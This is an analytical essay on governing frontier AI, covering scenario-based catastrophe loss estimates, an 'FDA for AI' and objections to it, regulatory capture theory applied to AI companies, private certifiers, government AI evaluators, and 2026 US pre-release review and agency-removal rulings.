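N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, and Zᵢ is the loss from the i-th one. In the simplest version, catastrophes arrive independently at an average rate of λ per year, with an average loss of ξ, so the expected loss per year is λ × ξ. A disaster that happens once every 50 years on average and costs $100 billion has an expected loss of $2 billion a year.

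Nobody can fill in these numbers without first describing the disaster. Catastrophes can be divided into those that people have observed, those that they have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Past data cover only the observed ones. Analysts who rely on such data may make the mistake that Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, which is to believe that nothing can be worse than the worst event so far. Writing scenarios helps people imagine new catastrophes before they happen.

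In each round, an agency writes a scenario and sends it to the underwriters. For example, a terrorist might use an AI model to design a nerve agent and spread it on the New York subway. The underwriters estimate the probability and the losses while watching for real events. The agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the scenario, and starts again. A good scenario includes at least one human or machine action that could have gone differently and prevented the disaster, which suggests where to put safeguards.

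The benefit of this exercise depends on what analysts would have thought of anyway. If an analyst would notice a scenario on their own with probability π, their estimate of the expected yearly loss is off by (π − 1)λξ on average. If π is 25 percent, the analyst would underestimate the expected loss from the $100 billion disaster by an average of $1.5 billion a year.

This calculation assumes that the underwriters are right on average. It allows for random errors in the loss estimates, which make the total less precise but do not bias it. However, underwriters who read the same alarming stories could all make the same mistake, and there would be no real catastrophe to correct them. The total also leaves out events nobody has imagined, and the paper warns that people who speculate regularly may become too confident that they have thought of everything.

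Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) proposed an AI version of a federal program for estimating losses from terrorism. They did so in August, after a new Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, had alarmed financial officials. Each year under the existing program, the Treasury Department describes a hypothetical terrorist attack in detail, and insurers estimate the property damage, business losses and disability claims, as well as how much the government would have to pay. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane exploding over data centers in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. Estimated losses from an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, exceeded $240 billion.

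All but the smallest insurers have had to participate since 2017, and at least 90 percent respond. This gives the Treasury far broader coverage than Lloyd's, the London insurance market, whose disaster exercises included 57 underwriting firms in 2023. The entire terrorism insurance program, which also shares the cost of extreme losses with insurers, costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year.

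Carpenter and colleagues recognize that an AI catastrophe could be global or set off others, while the Treasury's scenarios are narrow and specific. They reply that insurers already study many of the resulting losses, such as those from a cyberattack, whether or not AI causes them. They also point out that people considered terrorism uninsurable in late 2001, but insurers now cover it nationwide. In their view, underwriters would calm exaggerated fears by giving little weight to implausible scenarios.

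That last argument requires probabilities, but the terrorism exercise mainly estimates the losses if an attack happened, so it provides ξ but not λ. An approval regulator would also need to know how much releasing a particular model would increase λ. Loss estimates could help a regulator decide which dangers to test for and how much caution those dangers justify, but they cannot replace a test of the model itself. *Dark Speculation* does not claim that they can, and it takes no position on which form of regulation should use them.

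### Objections to licensing AI

Many critics would oppose an FDA for AI even if the tests were good. In the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson argue against requiring approval for new AI applications, and AI Now quotes their warning that it would lead to "technological stagnation". Delay would do harm, as it does with drugs. AI Now replies that nobody can weigh that harm without evidence of what AI products achieve, which companies currently have little reason to provide. The FDA made drug companies produce such evidence before they could sell a drug, and much of what people know about how drugs work came from that requirement.

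Carpenter's models suggest that the value of delay depends on whether a regulator can undo a mistake. A company can withdraw an AI model that runs only on its own computers, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so the case for waiting is stronger for downloadable models. Waiting also helps only if tests reveal something useful. While the tests are poor, a long review may delay a model's benefits without making anyone much safer.

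Some opponents would rely on lawsuits, self-regulation or existing agencies instead. At the 2023 hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery argued for strict rules on the riskiest uses of AI rather than on the technology itself, and worried that creating a new agency would slow regulation. Tutt had already argued that courts may act too slowly when it is hard to trace who caused a harm, and that separate agencies might apply different rules to the same algorithm in a car and in a drone. Carpenter and Ezell add that these approaches can be combined, since drug companies face both FDA approval and lawsuits.

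The concern about established companies is harder to answer. The AI Now Institute considers the FDA a clear example of how regulatory hurdles reduce competition. It also objects to the fees that drug companies pay for reviews, because they make the agency accountable to those companies for its budget. In *Why an Independent Agency?*, the institute warns that AI approval could turn into "check-box certification" and create openings for capture. Supporters of licensing reply that a high threshold would exempt small companies. Salvador's threshold, for instance, would apply only to very large training runs, though he concedes that computing power may be a poor guide to which models are safe.

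A threshold would not help a company trying to catch up with the leaders, because the company would have to cross it with less experience of the regulator than they have. In Carpenter's 2004 model, large firms gain from that experience even when the regulator is neutral. Feasibility also conflicts with competition if Carpenter and Ezell are right that approval works best with a small number of firms. An AI regulator would then be most practical in a market with few firms, and its critics fear that it would make such a market permanent.

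Another objection in the United States is that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech. The FDA's authority over a drug begins when a company markets it, and marketing is partly speech. AI Now suggests that an AI regulator might avoid some of this difficulty by controlling sales instead. Sales controls would cover companies that charge for their models, but not developers who publish the weights for free.

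## Evidence from AI policy: industry influence and the standing of government evaluators

Opponents of an FDA for AI often warn that the leading companies would control it. Carpenter has studied what would prove this kind of control. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the Gulf oil spill of 2010, he and his Harvard colleague David Moss edited a book on regulatory capture. Commentators on both left and right were then blaming captured regulators for these events, usually without much evidence.

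### What a claim of capture has to prove

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, require three things of anyone who claims that an industry has captured a regulator. The claimant must give an account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to dispute. They must show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. They must also show that the industry deliberately sought that shift and that its efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

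An industry may profit from a regulation, or have a motive to distort it, without having captured the regulator. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission would in time come to share the railroads' views. The letter shows only that one interested observer expected capture, though scholars have cited it ever since as proof that capture occurred. Carpenter and Moss think the best-documented American case is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business until Congress abolished it, but they find the evidence of the airlines' intent and action incomplete even there. They concede that such a strict test may miss real cases, but they consider false diagnoses far more common.

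They also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new policy and agency. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with none. The book's case studies mostly find limited capture, so Carpenter and Moss object when critics go straight from a finding of capture to a demand for deregulation.

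Stigler worried about capture in which established firms use regulation to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss think the more plausible recent cases involve corrosive capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for instance, two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the lenders they supervised. Deregulation would be a poor remedy for corrosive capture because it would give the companies more of what they wanted.

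The book's last chapters discuss consumer advocates, the courts, and the White House office that reviews agencies' rules as remedies for capture. Other chapters describe safeguards inside agencies. Carpenter and Moss suggest that such measures can prevent capture, but they present this as a hypothesis for further research.

### Studies of influence on AI policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, reports 17 interviews that Wei conducted with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities and civil society, and the researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Wei showed them a list of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting, or influence over which issues policymakers take up, came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence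 over academic research in 10, and information management in 9.

Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, rather than strict rules that shut out small competitors. Some described companies' attempts to widen an exemption for open-source models in the European Union's AI Act and to raise the computing threshold at which a model counts as advanced. But most did not think industry had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI.

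The counts measure what informed people believed after reading a list of possibilities, not how often agenda-setting works. The interviews are still useful evidence that companies are trying to influence policy. Wei and colleagues also cite a finding that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 percent from 2022 to 2023, and that industry had hired 85 percent of them. It is difficult to say that a policy has moved away from the public interest without an agreed goal for regulation. The experts named 14 goals, and apart from preventing harm, which came up in 15 interviews, none came up in more than seven.

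In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 27 patterns of corporate capture from earlier research and media reports, then looked for them in 100 news articles. The articles were published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The researchers found 249 cases. The most common kinds were narratives, such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and the evasion or contentious interpretation of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labor laws.

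A company that publicly attacks a proposed rule has certainly acted, and its purpose is usually clear, but counting attacks cannot show whether the rule changed as a result. Similarly, a company does not change copyright law by breaking it. Birhane and colleagues also point to Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who first called for "simplification" and then, in October 2025, openly for deregulation. This change of position at the top of government is closer to what the second part of the test requires. To complete the case, someone would have to show that the existing rules served the public better and that the companies' efforts helped change von der Leyen's mind.

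### Private certifiers

Because of the risk of capture, some people propose that government license private regulators instead of regulating AI itself. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, cites Carpenter and Moss for the point that capture can grow out of ordinary contact between regulators and companies, without corruption. Carpenter and Moss define capture more strictly than this suggests. They accept that regulators may come to think like the industry, but they call it capture only if companies deliberately brought it about for their own benefit and at the public's expense.

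Ball worries at least as much about other lobbies. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers, banks and media companies, and a single regulator would give them one place to press for restrictions, such as a rule that a licensed professional must check an AI system's work. Ball also doubts that Congress would pay for a good regulator. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips has lacked money and modern computer systems, even though both parties often supported the controls.

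Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license several private bodies, each of which would set safety and security standards. AI developers could choose to join one and would then undergo an annual audit. In return, nobody could sue a certified developer for harm that users caused by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body could revoke a developer's certificate, and the commission could revoke the private body's license.

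The obvious danger is that developers would choose the most lenient certifier. Carpenter and Moss describe banks similarly choosing their legal form to get the least rigorous regulator, and treat this as a route to corrosive capture. Ball answers that developers would lose their protection from lawsuits if the commission revoked their certifier's license. A careful company would therefore avoid a lax certifier, because a disaster caused by another client could strip the company of its own protection.

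This might work with many developers and many certifiers. But there are few frontier developers, and if most of them used the same certifier, revoking its license would expose almost the whole industry to lawsuits at once. The commission might then hesitate, much as the FDA hesitates to withdraw a drug it has approved. Certifiers would also need staff who understand frontier models, and many of them would come from the companies and might still own stock in them. Ball suggests requiring staff to sell that stock, keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff with an industry background. These rules would address conflicts of interest, but certifiers would still have a reason to please developers, because they depend on developers choosing them.

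### The British and American evaluators

Britain and the United States already have government bodies that test frontier models. Both began as AI safety institutes and have since dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The last change followed an executive order that, according to the FDA (2026), told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in non-statutory documents. An agency's reputation depends partly on its history and mission, and repeated name changes make both harder to recognize.

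Carpenter developed his theory by studying agencies with legal powers, so applying it to these evaluators is an inference. Neither can block a model, and both depend on developers to let them test models before release, which makes the companies an audience whose support the evaluators must keep. Publishing a damaging result may make the next developer less willing to cooperate. By contrast, a drug company that dislikes the FDA's last decision still has to submit its next drug to the agency.

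The British institute has given outsiders more to judge by publishing evaluations, including one of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Scientists can check its methods, which affects its technical reputation, and later compare its findings with what a model did in use, which affects its performative reputation. An institute can build both without a veto. Its moral reputation is weaker when its access depends on companies' consent, because a skeptic can always ask what it agreed to leave out.

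The American center also began with some technical standing. Ball wrote in 2025 that both institutes had, by most accounts, hired able experts. But ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the American center has since lost staff and stopped publishing its research. In April 2026 the center got a new director, who left the post within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute has been filling in. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

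CAISSI's independence from the White House is also in doubt. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. According to the same report, the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials about six months earlier to help run the center. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress test results to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

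Either could happen, but the center would still depend on the White House. Pinchot's forestry bureau had the support of a broad coalition, while CAISI's known outside support is weaker. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money, and in August members of Congress began asking why its reports had stopped appearing. Publication has not resumed. Support from a company the center evaluates may do little to improve its moral reputation, although by Carpenter and Moss's test it is not evidence of capture.

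### American pre-release review in 2026

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, compared government review of new AI models to drug approval ("just like an FDA drug"). The executive order that President Trump issued on June 2 was much weaker. It asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). Participation was voluntary, and the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The order mainly aimed to give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks.

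The government also placed export controls on Anthropic's models and later lifted them. Export controls restrict what a company may supply to foreigners, and unlike the June review, they are binding. In July the departing White House AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

Officials worked out the details of the review in private. In early August, Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that much of the process was confidential. The White House finalized its testing framework that month but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read the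 framework, while open-source developers had largely not been given a preview. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked for its publication. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that the country should not accept AI outputs on "institutional faith" alone, without evidence that others can verify.

Six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It contained four commitments and no dates. The dates came in December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

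| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance |

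The companies have a date for hiring an auditor but no date for completing an audit. Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license the auditors and could disqualify a careless one. As of November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance with the accord.

A company could decline the June review and release its model anyway, so the review was not gatekeeping in the legal sense. But a company might still agree to it for fear of what the government could do by other means, as the export controls on Anthropic had shown, and that would give officials some of a gatekeeper's influence. The FDA's gatekeeping, however, works largely because companies know what evidence the agency requires and expect it to be competent enough to refuse them if they lack it. A company that has not seen the framework cannot prepare for the review and can only guess what would displease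 the officials in charge.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train models to pass tests they had seen, and details of a dangerous capability could help attackers. Neither concern obviously justifies hiding who conducts the review, what they look for, or what happens when a model does badly. The White House has also given up some conceptual power by keeping its standard secret, because nobody can copy it the way other countries copied the FDA's trial phases.

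Reading the framework early also helps large companies. That alone does not prove capture, since in Carpenter's 2004 model large firms benefit when a neutral regulator is familiar with them. But here the government could reduce the advantage by publishing the framework.

### The cut from 90 days to 30

The administration considered a 90-day review period before settling on 30 days. This change alone does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for corrosive capture, although it resembles such capture because companies that want to release models quickly would generally prefer the shorter period.

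It first needs an account of how long a review ought to last. Ninety days might allow more thorough testing, but it would also delay any benefits from the model. Someone would have to show that the tests officials cared about could not fit into 30 days. The second part is difficult because the 90-day period was never in force. Carpenter and Moss compare a weakened rule either with what legislators intended or with what the public interest requires. This review had no statute behind it, so the comparison has to rest on the disputed account of the public interest.

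Intent and action are also unproved. The companies had a motive, but that alone does not meet the test. Investigators would need drafts, meeting records or testimony showing that companies asked for the cut and that their request made a difference. The administration may have had its own reasons for the cut. Krishnan's rejection of licensing a month later suggests that officials were already wary of anything resembling drug approval.

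Even if all three parts were proved, this would probably be weak capture, since a voluntary 30-day review is likely better for the public than no review. The remedy would then be to strengthen the review rather than scrap it.

### Dismissing the heads of agencies

Congress has often tried to protect regulators from politics by letting the president dismiss their leaders only for cause, such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ended most of that protection when it held 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission in this way. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had allowed such protections. The new rule covers the heads of agencies that exercise executive power,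 including multimember commissions.

The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve in a companion case, *Trump v. Cook*, because of the long tradition of national-bank independence. Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey's Executor Overturned* (2026) suggests that the exception may be unique. Congress probably could not avoid the rule by having the Federal Reserve regulate AI, because the Court said that Congress may not assign it regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy" (quoted in Jones Day 2026).

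The president could therefore dismiss at will the leaders of an independent federal AI commission with the power to license models. The same is probably true of the federal version of Ball's commission, since licensing private regulators looks like an executive power. Ball's plan also lets states set up such commissions, and a ruling about the president's powers would not apply to those.

The FDA never had this protection, since presidents could always dismiss its commissioner. On Carpenter's account, the agency's reputation protected it instead. *Slaughter* leaves a new regulator with little protection other than reputation, which it has not yet had time to earn.

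The courts might treat a body that only tests models differently. Morgan Lewis (2026) points to the Court's remark that some offices Congress creates may carry no executive power. But Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that Chief Justice Roberts's examples were federal courts and the Federal Reserve, and neither much resembles an AI evaluator. Congress could try to protect the head of a testing institute from removal and see whether the courts allow it. If it also gave the institute a veto over model releases, the argument for an exception would be much weaker.
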